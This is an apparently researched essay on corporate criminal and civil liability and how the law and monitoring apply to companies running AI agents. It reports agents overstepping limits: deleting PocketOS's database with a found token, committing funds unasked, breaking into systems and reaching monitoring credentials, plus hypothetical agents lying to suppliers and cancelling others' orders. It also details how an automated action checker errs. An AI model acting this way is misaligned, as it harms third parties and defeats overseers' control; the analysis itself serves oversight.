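The latest agreement is with Ultra Electronics, a defence supplier. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Deferred Prosecution Agreement ("DPA") Tracker*, Ultra admitted failing to prevent bribery over three public contracts it had pursued through agents in Oman and Algeria. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier* puts the penalty at £10 million, plus £4.8 million for the cost of the investigation. The case took eight years from 2018, when Ultra reported its suspicions.

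HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA* notes that an overhaul of the company's compliance after a change of ownership affected the negotiations. The overhaul would not have supported the defence at trial, because the defence concerns the procedures in place when the bribery happened. Settlements therefore reward companies for improving their procedures, but reveal little about how good the original procedures would have had to be. Even a company that might have a good defence can have strong reasons to settle. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* points out that a conviction can affect a company's ability to win public contracts, and losing those could easily cost a defence supplier more than £15 million.

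A second contested trial may be coming. In April 2025 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged United Insurance Brokers with failing to prevent bribes that its intermediaries allegedly paid to officials in Ecuador for reinsurance contracts worth $38 million. The SFO's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery* says this would be the first of its failure-to-prevent cases to go before a jury, as the Crown Prosecution Service brought the Skansen case. The trial is set for June 2027, according to MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*. That is more than eleven years after the end of the period covered by the charge.

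### Tax and fraud

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began its first prosecution for the tax offence in August 2025, almost eight years after the offence took effect. It charged Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport, and six individuals in a case about allegedly false claims for research and development tax relief. Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025) reports that the defendants had not entered pleas and that the trial was listed for 27 September 2027.

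HMRC publishes unusually detailed figures on the cases it considers. ICAEW's *Tax news in brief* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 HMRC had made one charging decision, was pursuing 11 investigations and was reviewing 32 other possible cases. It had reviewed and rejected another 126. White (2026), in *HMRC Investigating 13 Cos. For Failure To Prevent Tax Fraud*, puts the number of investigations at 13 in July 2026.

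No charge for failure to prevent fraud had become public by early December 2026. Clifford Chance found no publicised case in the offence's first year, and the SFO neither confirms nor denies whether it has opened investigations. It is too soon to read much into this because, as Warlow and Clegg point out in *The failure to prevent fraud offence*, the offence does not apply to conduct before it took effect and corporate investigations are complex. If a company had reported a fraud on the day the offence took effect and the case moved at the pace of Ultra's, it would end in 2033.

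Instead of charging a failure-to-prevent offence, prosecutors may prefer to use a rule in force since 29 June 2026, under which a company can be guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. Clifford Chance expects this rule to be easier to use in many cases, because prosecutors don't have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company. Horder criticised an earlier version, limited to economic crimes, for having no procedures defence. A company with excellent procedures could therefore avoid liability for a junior employee's fraud but not for a senior manager's.

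### Does the low number of cases mean success?

A low number of cases could mean the offences work. Companies might have improved their procedures and prevented crimes, or satisfied investigators that their procedures were good enough. Mondaq notes that prosecutors consider the defence before they charge anyone, so it can end a case without the public hearing of it. Some of HMRC's 126 rejections fit this account. Ross Martin's *Corporate criminal offences six monthly update* reports that HMRC dropped cases because it was satisfied with companies' explanations, but also because it could not establish that anyone had deliberately helped with tax evasion. Only the first reason might reflect good procedures.

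Evidence on what companies changed is thin. In a British government survey of 500 small and medium-sized firms involved in exporting, published in 2015, about two-thirds had heard of the Bribery Act or its corporate offence, but fewer than half said they had introduced procedures to prevent bribery. The survey relied on firms' descriptions of their own conduct, excluded large companies, and did not check whether the procedures worked or measure bribery before and after the Act. On fraud, DWF describes many businesses rushing to adopt policies before September 2025, and Irwin Mitchell's *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* describes improved compliance across the corporate sector. Neither law firm gives figures, and both sell advice on the subject. One would also expect a rush to adopt policies if companies were mainly producing paperwork.

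The other explanation is that authorities rarely enforce the offences. Hogan Lovells attributes the lack of tax cases to several factors. Prosecutors must prove that someone evaded tax, that someone helped, and that the company failed to prevent that help. Companies can also afford to fight, and HMRC has usually preferred to recover the money through civil procedures. According to TaxWatch's *The best spent money in Whitehall?*, more people were prosecuted for fishing offences than for tax fraud in the latest year it examined. The SFO has also struggled. Bloomberg Law's *Mining Executives Fraud Charges Dropped After SFO Case Collapses* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the SFO dropped charges against three people in the London Mining bribery case, a decade after it began investigating.

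Weak enforcement seems to explain most of the tax and bribery record better than deterrence does. If deterrence were the main cause, there should be some evidence that the underlying crimes had become rarer, and nobody has produced any. But the two explanations are compatible. A large company may spend heavily on procedures because a conviction would be disastrous, even if the chance of one is small.

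Whichever explanation is right, the standard remains vague. In the wholesaler's case, a full defence against a £1 million fine led to real monitoring only if courts rejected paper compliance more than nine times in ten. A company can learn almost nothing about how often courts would reject it from one verdict without reasons. The United Insurance Brokers trial would help, but not much if it also ends in a verdict without reasons.

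Researchers could test the fraud offence's effect by comparing companies just above its size threshold with those just below it, before and after September 2025. They could use customer complaints or corrections to accounts as signs of fraud. This would be a better test than counting prosecutions, though it would probably understate the effect, because the Home Office expects large companies to impose anti-fraud terms on smaller firms that act for them.

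Detection may also improve. In October 2026 the SFO gave companies a direct line to its head of legal services to speed up settlements. The government said the same day that it would go ahead with paying whistleblowers, according to Law360's *SFO Opens Direct Line To Speed Corporate Self-Reporting*. A company that expects an employee to report a violation has more reason to report it first.

### When no person commits the crime

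Suppose the wholesaler is large enough for the fraud offence to apply. Its purchasing agent falsely tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, and the supplier cuts its price. If the purchasing manager had dishonestly sent that message to save the wholesaler money, he would have committed fraud by false representation. The wholesaler would then have to prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud.

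If the AI agent invents the offer without any human requesting it or knowing about it, the wholesaler almost certainly commits no failure-to-prevent offence. All three offences require a crime by an associated person. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) explains that "person" in a British statute normally includes companies and other bodies of people as well as human beings. It does not include software. The Home Office says that an "agent" is typically anyone with authority to make contracts for the company, but the word refers to a person in law, so it does not cover the AI purchasing agent. Fraud also requires dishonesty, and facilitating tax evasion has to be deliberate. No court has ruled on an AI case of this kind.

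In one of the Home Office's examples, accounts staff inflate a company's profits to attract investors, and the company is liable unless its procedures were reasonable. Oddly, if an AI system produced the same false accounts unprompted and nobody noticed, the court would never consider the company's procedures, however careless the company had been. The June 2026 rule on senior managers does not solve this problem, since it also needs a human offender. Slabe's proposed offence would avoid it, because the trigger is harm caused by the AI system rather than a person's crime.

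Renting the agent from another company makes little difference. A supplier that only provides software to the wholesaler is probably not an associated person, because the Home Office excludes those who provide services to a company rather than on its behalf. A contractor that ran the agent and negotiated for the wholesaler could be an associated person, since the law treats a company as a person. But the prosecution would still have to prove that the contractor, or someone working for it, had committed fraud.

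The offence covers the agent's lies once an employee joins in. A manager who tells the agent to invent rival offers commits fraud, and the wholesaler then needs its reasonable-procedures defence. A manager who reads the agent's messages, realises that the offers are false and lets them continue may also be guilty, depending on what he does and intends. If nobody reads the messages, nobody is guilty and the wholesaler is not liable for this offence. Reading them and stopping the lies is equally safe, but it costs money and creates the risk that a manager will notice false offers and keep quiet. The offence therefore gives the wholesaler a reason to supervise the people who use the agent, but little reason to check what the agent does on its own.

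## What the law now asks of AI deployers

The supplier that cut its price because of an invented rival offer could still sue the wholesaler, since a civil claim does not require a crime. In December 2026, private claims like this are the main legal pressure on most companies that run AI agents, and the claimant usually has to prove that the company was careless. The European Union has legislated monitoring duties for deployers, but they have not taken effect and will not apply to most purchasing agents. Several liability bills are before the US Congress, and the strictest target developers.

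### Claims for carelessness in Britain

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, has issued one on unintended harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the statement treats negligence as the usual basis for a claim where no contract settles the matter. If nobody was at fault, the victim normally bears the loss. The main exception is for defective products that kill or injure someone or damage private property. For AI, this exception probably matters only where the software is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance.

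Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it supervised them well. The taskforce thinks this does not extend to an AI tool, because a tool is not a person. Suppose one of the wholesaler's human buyers carelessly cancels a stranger's order. If the stranger has a good claim against the buyer, the wholesaler has to pay, however closely it supervised him. If an AI agent cancels the order, the stranger has to show that people at the wholesaler were careless in choosing, testing or running the agent. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by replacing an employee with an agent, which is an odd result for the riskier kinds of work.

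The taskforce's approach to negligence narrows this gap. The taskforce looks for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, not for fault in the output itself. It considers that a deployer could be liable for what an AI system does on its own unless the harm was unforeseeable. Professionals could be negligent if they use an unsuitable model, fail to validate its output, or do not use AI where a competent colleague would have. A deployer is less likely to be liable when an outsider misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the deployer should have prevented the misuse.

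Deployers are in a weaker position when an agent makes false statements. The taskforce expects that courts would usually treat statements by a chatbot on a company's website as the company's own. A Canadian tribunal has already decided a case this way. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after paying full price. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that the tribunal held the airline liable, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

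The Misrepresentation Act 1967, an older English statute, is even more useful to the misled supplier. Under the Act, a party that brings another into a contract with a false statement must pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. If a court attributed the agent's message to the wholesaler, the supplier would have to prove only that the message was false and led it to agree. The wholesaler would then have to prove its defence, much as a Canadian polluter does. It is unclear how it could, since nobody at the wholesaler believed anything about the rival's offer. Evidence of careful supervision might not satisfy the defence, because the Act requires belief in the statement.

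### Singapore's imaginary case

In discussions IMDA published in May 2026, lawyers considered a hypothetical about a computer-use agent, which operates a screen and browser much as a person would. The agent departed from its instructions and caused losses to third parties. The lawyers compared the result under negligence with that under strict liability without a defence.

Under negligence, the third parties would struggle, as usual, to prove who was careless and that the loss was foreseeable. Strict liability would spare the victims and the agent's users costly disputes over how to divide the blame. But the group feared that it would have no clear limits, and that people who no longer bore the cost of accidents would take less care to avoid them.

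The wholesaler's agent could cause a similar loss. Suppose the wholesaler runs short of lettuce, and its agent gets into a restaurant's account on a grower's website and cancels the restaurant's order to free some stock. The restaurant loses an evening's trade. It has no contract with the wholesaler, and it can't rely on any promises the agent's supplier made to the wholesaler, because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

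If the restaurant sues for negligence, it has to choose between the wholesaler, the firm that built the agent and the developer of the model, and then prove what that company should have done differently. English courts also seldom award damages for purely financial losses in negligence. Under strict liability without a defence, the restaurant would only have to prove the cancellation and its losses. The wholesaler would pay, and could try to recover some of that from its suppliers.

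Under strict liability with a due-diligence defence, the restaurant would again prove only the cancellation and its losses. The wholesaler would then have to explain why its agent could log in to other people's accounts and whether anyone read the login alerts. If the explanation was good enough, the restaurant would get nothing. Victims would therefore find it much easier to expose a careless deployer, but the model would not help them against a careful one.

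Most of the Singapore group thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases if courts adapted them. IMDA's paper leaves out criminal law and insurance and recommends no particular policy, but it lists options for further study, including legal presumptions to help claimants who cannot prove fault. A presumption that the deployer was careless unless it produced evidence to the contrary would have nearly the same effect as a reverse burden.

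### Europe's monitoring duties

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act lists what a deployer of a "high-risk" AI system has to do. It must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor how the system operates
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
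- report serious incidents immediately

The duties in Article 26 cover monitoring and reporting, whereas the Canadian defence rewards only monitoring. A deployer can breach these duties without harming anyone, so the article is direct regulation, of the kind that Arlen and Kraakman suggested for firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. A firm with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000, which it might well be able to afford.

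The authority has to establish the breach. Care beyond the listed steps is not a separate defence, but an authority setting a fine considers whether the breach was intentional or negligent, what precautions the firm had in place and whether the firm itself reported the problem. In that respect the regime resembles sanctions law.

The duties were to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Other parts of the Act already apply. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that regulators can now fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content properly.

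Buying lettuce is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 26 won't apply to the wholesaler's purchasing agent even after 2027. The article would apply if the wholesaler used an AI system to choose between job applicants. Sorting systems by use makes sense for protecting people from unfair decisions, but it leaves out agents that can do serious damage with a payment account.

Even for the systems it covers, Article 26 sets no frequency for monitoring and ties the task to the provider's instructions. A provider might ask for little monitoring to make its product attractive, or demand impossibly close supervision so that it can blame the deployer later. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. The British sanctions cases took years to reach a decision, and a deployer that deleted its logs as soon as the law allowed could have no evidence that it took care.

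### Europe's product liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of fault. Showing that it took care is not a defence. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. How hard the manufacturer itself looked is irrelevant to this defence, which member states may exclude.

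Only human beings can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss or corruption of non-professional data. The restaurant and the misled supplier could therefore claim nothing. Most deployers are outside the directive, but a deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service or on the market.

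The wholesaler could be liable for the food, however. If it is based in the EU and its agent buys contaminated lettuce from a European grower, it can normally avoid liability under the directive by telling injured customers who supplied the lettuce. If the agent buys from a grower outside the EU, the wholesaler may be the importer, and an importer is liable however carefully it checked. An agent that shops for the lowest price could make the wholesaler an importer without any employee deciding to import anything. Limiting which countries the agent may buy from would be a simple precaution.

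Under the directive, a court can also order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case, and it must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. This presumption is narrower than requiring the defendant to prove it took care, but it similarly makes withheld records count against the company that holds them. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

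### Three American states

Colorado came close to imposing a general duty of care on deployers. Its 2024 law would have required them to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and would have presumed that they had done so if they ran a risk-management programme and carried out the required assessments. The state postponed the law, a federal judge suspended its enforcement in April 2026, and the legislature then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027, drops the duty of care. It instead requires companies that use automated systems in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to give notice, explain unfavourable outcomes and offer a human review.

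Human review at a rejected applicant's request is a form of monitoring, but it catches only errors that the applicant notices and complains about. Applicants whom an AI system wrongly accepts have no reason to ask for a review.

Since January 2026, Texas law has prohibited developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. A company also has a defence against liability if it discovered the violation through its own testing, through feedback from others, or through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

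The Texas rule addresses the problem that Arlen identified, in which a firm avoids monitoring because it might find a violation. Under the rule, finding the violation protects the firm. The firm does not have to report it, unlike a polluter that wants a lower fine from the EPA. But the rule applies to very little that an AI agent is likely to do by accident, because the main prohibitions require intent. A company that intended to discriminate would have little need for testing to discover it. The defence would be more useful in a law that covers unintended harm.

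California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took ordinary care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. In the restaurant's case, the wholesaler could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted alone. But AB 316 does not change the burden of proof, so the restaurant would still have to prove that the wholesaler was careless.

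### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would be more effective. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In that remark, he addressed developers' liability but not what deployers owe.

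On 9 October 2026, a White House task force told AI companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and to repair any harm. It threatened consequences but did not specify them, so a company can't compare the consequences of reporting an incident with those of keeping quiet. Under sanctions and environmental law, that comparison determined whether companies reported.

Existing law may also be weaker than the administration assumes. The main federal hacking statute generally requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, who favours holding developers liable even if they took care, warned that nobody might be liable if an agent did something that would be a crime for a human. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil claims. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm told a Senate hearing that state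 tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers against unfair and deceptive practices could both apply. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

Ohm and Weil are probably both right, because they were discussing different things. A claimant who can prove carelessness doesn't need to prove criminal intent, so the gap in criminal law does not leave every victim without a remedy. But few precedents define how careful a deployer has to be, which makes it hard for companies to plan their monitoring.

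### Bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems, including financial and psychological harm. A developer would be liable if its product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had exercised "all possible care". It would also be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. The bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not treat a surprising ability as separate from its product. Following safety regulations would help a developer in court but not guarantee that it won.

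A deployer would be liable in three situations:

- it substantially modified the system in a way the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated
- it intentionally misused the system, and the misuse caused the harm
- the developer was insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm

The court must dismiss the deployer from the case at the deployer's request if the developer is in court and able to pay, and the deployer neither modified nor misused the system. Suppose the wholesaler's agent causes harm because of a defect in the model. The wholesaler owes nothing under the bill if the developer is solvent and a party to the case, even if nobody has checked the agent's orders for a year. But if the developer has gone bankrupt, the wholesaler is liable to the same extent as the developer would have been, even if it tested the agent every week. The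 wholesaler could try to recover the money from the developer, but the developer may have none.

The bill therefore gives deployers a good reason to choose a developer with money and an American presence, but almost no reason to monitor. A wholesaler that ran its agent on a free model from a foreign laboratory would take the greatest risk. Developers might partly make up for the lack of incentive to monitor by requiring supervision in their terms of use. It is unclear whether a deployer that ignored those terms would be intentionally misusing the product, since it would still be using the agent to buy food, as the developer intended.

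The bill also appears to limit who can bring private claims. Its headings refer to harm to businesses, but the section on who may sue lists individuals, groups of individuals and government attorneys, not companies. The National Law Review reports that claimants would have four years to sue, and that the law would cover harm that occurred before its enactment if the suit was filed afterwards.

Hawley's later bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, covers a narrower subject but applies more directly to deployers. It would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a different test for each group. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards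 against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Roll Call, writing before the senators released the bill, described the operator's offence as reckless deployment.

On either description, an operator that was only careless would not be liable. As with Britain's fraud offence, an operator could also be less likely to be held liable if it never read its agent's alerts, because reading one and leaving the agent running would be evidence of what it knew. A court might decide that deploying a capable agent without any monitoring was reckless in itself, but the prosecution would have to prove the operator's state of mind.

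Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in October 2026 (Targeted News Service). According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. This is strict liability without a defence, so victims would not have to argue about precautions. If a deployer could have prevented an accident by monitoring its agent but the developer had to pay for it, the developer would have to rely on contracts and prices to make the deployer monitor.

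The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026, would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It is the proposal most likely to give ordinary deployers a reason to monitor, although the claimant usually has to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another duty of care for AI firms. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would also override state AI laws, which could put the rules in Texas, Colorado and California at risk.

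None of these proposals has become law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### How close each rule comes

The table compares the rules as they apply to a company that uses an AI agent, not to the developer that built the model. The last column rates how close each rule comes to strict liability with a due-diligence defence.

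| Law or proposal | What makes a deployer liable | Effect of care, and who proves it | Monitoring required | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Breach of a listed duty, with or without harm | Lowers the fine; the authority proves the breach | Oversight, monitoring, logs and incident reports | Has the monitoring but no liability for harm |
| EU Product Liability Directive (from 9 December 2026) | Harm from a defective product that it substantially modified or imported | No defence of care | None | Stricter, but reaches few deployers |
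| Colorado (from January 2027) | Failure to give notice, an explanation or a review | Not a general defence | Human review on request | Not close |
| Texas | Use of AI for a prohibited purpose, usually with intent | No liability if the company's own testing found the violation | None, but testing can earn the defence | Has a useful defence but no strict liability |
| California AB 316 | Whatever existing law requires, often negligence | Frees the deployer; in negligence the claimant proves carelessness | None | Not close; removes one excuse |
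| Negligence in England and Singapore | Careless conduct that causes foreseeable harm | Frees the deployer; the claimant proves carelessness | Whatever reasonable care requires | Not close; the burden is on the claimant |
| English Misrepresentation Act 1967 | A false statement that leads to a contract | Frees a deployer that proves a reasonable belief | None | Closest, but only for false statements |
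| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Substantial modification, intentional misuse or a developer that cannot answer | Monitoring makes no difference | None | Not close |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill) | Knowing or reckless use of an agent that hacks | The prosecutor or claimant proves the state of mind | None | Not close |
| Trump America AI Act (draft) | Breach of a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Frees the deployer; the claimant would normally prove the breach | Whatever the duty requires | Closer to negligence |
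| CLAIM Act (draft) | Targets developers | Reasonable care does not free a developer | None for deployers | Strict liability for developers, without the defence |

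## What monitoring of AI agents can catch and what it costs

Under a due-diligence defence, a court has to decide how closely a company should have monitored its AI agent. Official guidance on this is starting to appear, such as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, it recommends logging, regular audits, real-time monitoring and checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions. A court could use guidance like this as a starting point, as Canadian judges do with industry standards.

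The table lists seven measures that a court could reasonably ask about.

| Measure | Type | The wholesaler's version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent may touch | Preventive | A payment cap, and no access to other companies' accounts |
| Human approval of chosen actions | Mainly preventive | The purchasing manager approves each new supplier |
| Tamper-evident logs | Policing | A record of orders and payments that the agent cannot alter |
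| Automated checks on actions | Both | Software that blocks odd payments and reports them |
| Sampling and review | Policing | An employee reads a random selection of orders |
| A way to stop and undo | Preventive, since it limits the damage | A switch that freezes payments, and a delay before money leaves |
| Incident reporting | Policing | Staff tell the directors, and the directors tell the authority |

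### Limits, and the PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* that the agent ran into a problem with login details during another task and deleted an unrelated storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and no one had to confirm it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

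The agent had found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens restricted to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design did not make the right choice obvious.

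A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if nobody was watching. Such limits take little work to maintain, but they take more when the agent needs to do many different things. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability and network access breaks the isolation. Limits also don't stop harmful actions that fall within them. If the wholesaler caps payments at £5,000, its agent can still pay £4,000 to a sanctioned supplier.

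### People approve almost everything

Requiring a person's approval can stop an agent from making a commitment nobody wanted. *Acting with AI* recounts the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Requiring his approval for any spending would have prevented this, provided he read the request.

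Evidence from coding agents suggests that many people asked to approve an agent's actions wouldn't stop a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent once a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

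The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with automated checks. Even so, the fall over the course of a session should worry any deployer whose defence depends on an employee clicking "approve" all day.

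People can also trust a machine's work too much when they have plenty of time to check it. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. *Acting with AI* attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output without checking it.

When Anthropic's agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Some of those rejections are probably about taste and not danger, but they show that people read the plans. The wholesaler would therefore do better to have its purchasing manager approve new suppliers and a weekly buying plan instead of every order. It should also check that the approvals happen, because a quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent start in a mode that skips permission requests.

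### Logs that the agent cannot change

A log is tamper-evident if any later change to it leaves a trace. In a common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. If the company regularly sends the latest code to an outsider, it can't rewrite the whole log undetected either.

The agent should have no means of altering the log. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for a cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the records of its own conduct.

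To explain a bad order, the wholesaler's log would need to include not only payments but also the instructions the agent received, the supplier information it read, the result of each check and the name of anyone who approved the order. *Acting with AI* treats this kind of record as the main evidence of where an agent departed from its assignment. But a person or software has to read the log to catch a problem.

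### Automated checks and false alarms

An automated checker reads each action that an agent proposes and blocks the ones that look dangerous. In Anthropic's version, a fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower model then rechecks whatever the filter flagged. The checker sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. In the experiment with paid testers, this system blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

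Such a checker can still create a lot of work. Suppose the wholesaler's agents take 100,000 actions a month, ten of them harmful. The checker catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

- Real alerts: 90 percent of 10, or 9
- False alarms: 1 percent of 99,990, or about 1,000
- Review time at three minutes per alert: about 50 hours

Fewer than one alert in a hundred flags a harmful action, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one. If an hour of an employee's time costs £25, reviewing the alerts costs £15,000 a year, the same as the wholesaler's monitoring in the earlier example, and one harmful action a month still goes undetected.

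Anthropic has published error rates for both stages of its checker. The next table applies them to the wholesaler's 100,000 actions.

| Checker | False alarms a month | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1,000 | 9 | 50 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone (8.5% false alarms, 6.6% missed) | 8,500 | 9.3 | 425 |
| Anthropic's two stages together (0.4% false alarms, 17% missed) | 400 | 8.3 | 20 |

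Relying on the fast filter alone would take about 405 more hours a month and catch one more harmful action. At £25 an hour, the wholesaler would pay about £10,000 to catch that action. The expense is worth it if the typical harm is a payment to a sanctioned company that could lead to a £300,000 fine, but not if it is a duplicate order for lettuce. A court applying Arlen and Kraakman's test of whether a missing measure was worth its cost would therefore need to know what kind of harm the checker was looking for.

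The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. The same error could occur if a manager told the wholesaler's agent to make sure the company never ran out of lettuce. A checker might treat that instruction as permission to cancel a restaurant's order.

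Human reviewers can miss many of the real problems that the checker flags. If they recognised real alerts as rarely as Anthropic's testers recognised dangerous commands, they would stop about one of the nine. They might do better because they would know that software had already flagged each action, but a hundred false alarms in a row would make it harder to stay alert. The software could instead block actions without a human decision. Anthropic does this and has the agent look for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. For the wholesaler, however, a false alarm could lose an honest supplier an order.

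### Sampling what nobody flagged

Reviewing alerts does not help the wholesaler find the harmful actions that its checker missed. It could read a random sample of actions, but sampling is a poor way to find rare ones. Reading 1,000 of the 100,000 actions would take another 50 hours and have only about a 10 percent chance of turning up any of the ten harmful ones.

Sampling works much better for common faults. If 2 percent of orders go to suppliers whose certificates have expired, a sample of 200 orders has a 98 percent chance of including at least one such order, and reading the sample takes ten hours. The manager could use random samples to find common faults and spend the rest of his time on the riskiest actions, such as first payments to new bank accounts.

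A deployer could also copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally add a fake dangerous request, with no real payment attached, to the manager's queue. If he approved seven out of ten of these, the directors would know that the approval step was not working. A record of him refusing nine out of ten would be much better evidence of the company's care than a policy that tells him to be careful.

### Stopping and undoing

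Customers who deleted something through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had used a different route on which deletion was immediate. Railway recovered PocketOS's database and extended the 48-hour delay to that route, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. PocketOS could have protected itself by keeping a recent backup somewhere the agent couldn't reach. A payment is harder to reverse than a deletion, so the wholesaler might hold the first payment to any new supplier for a day.

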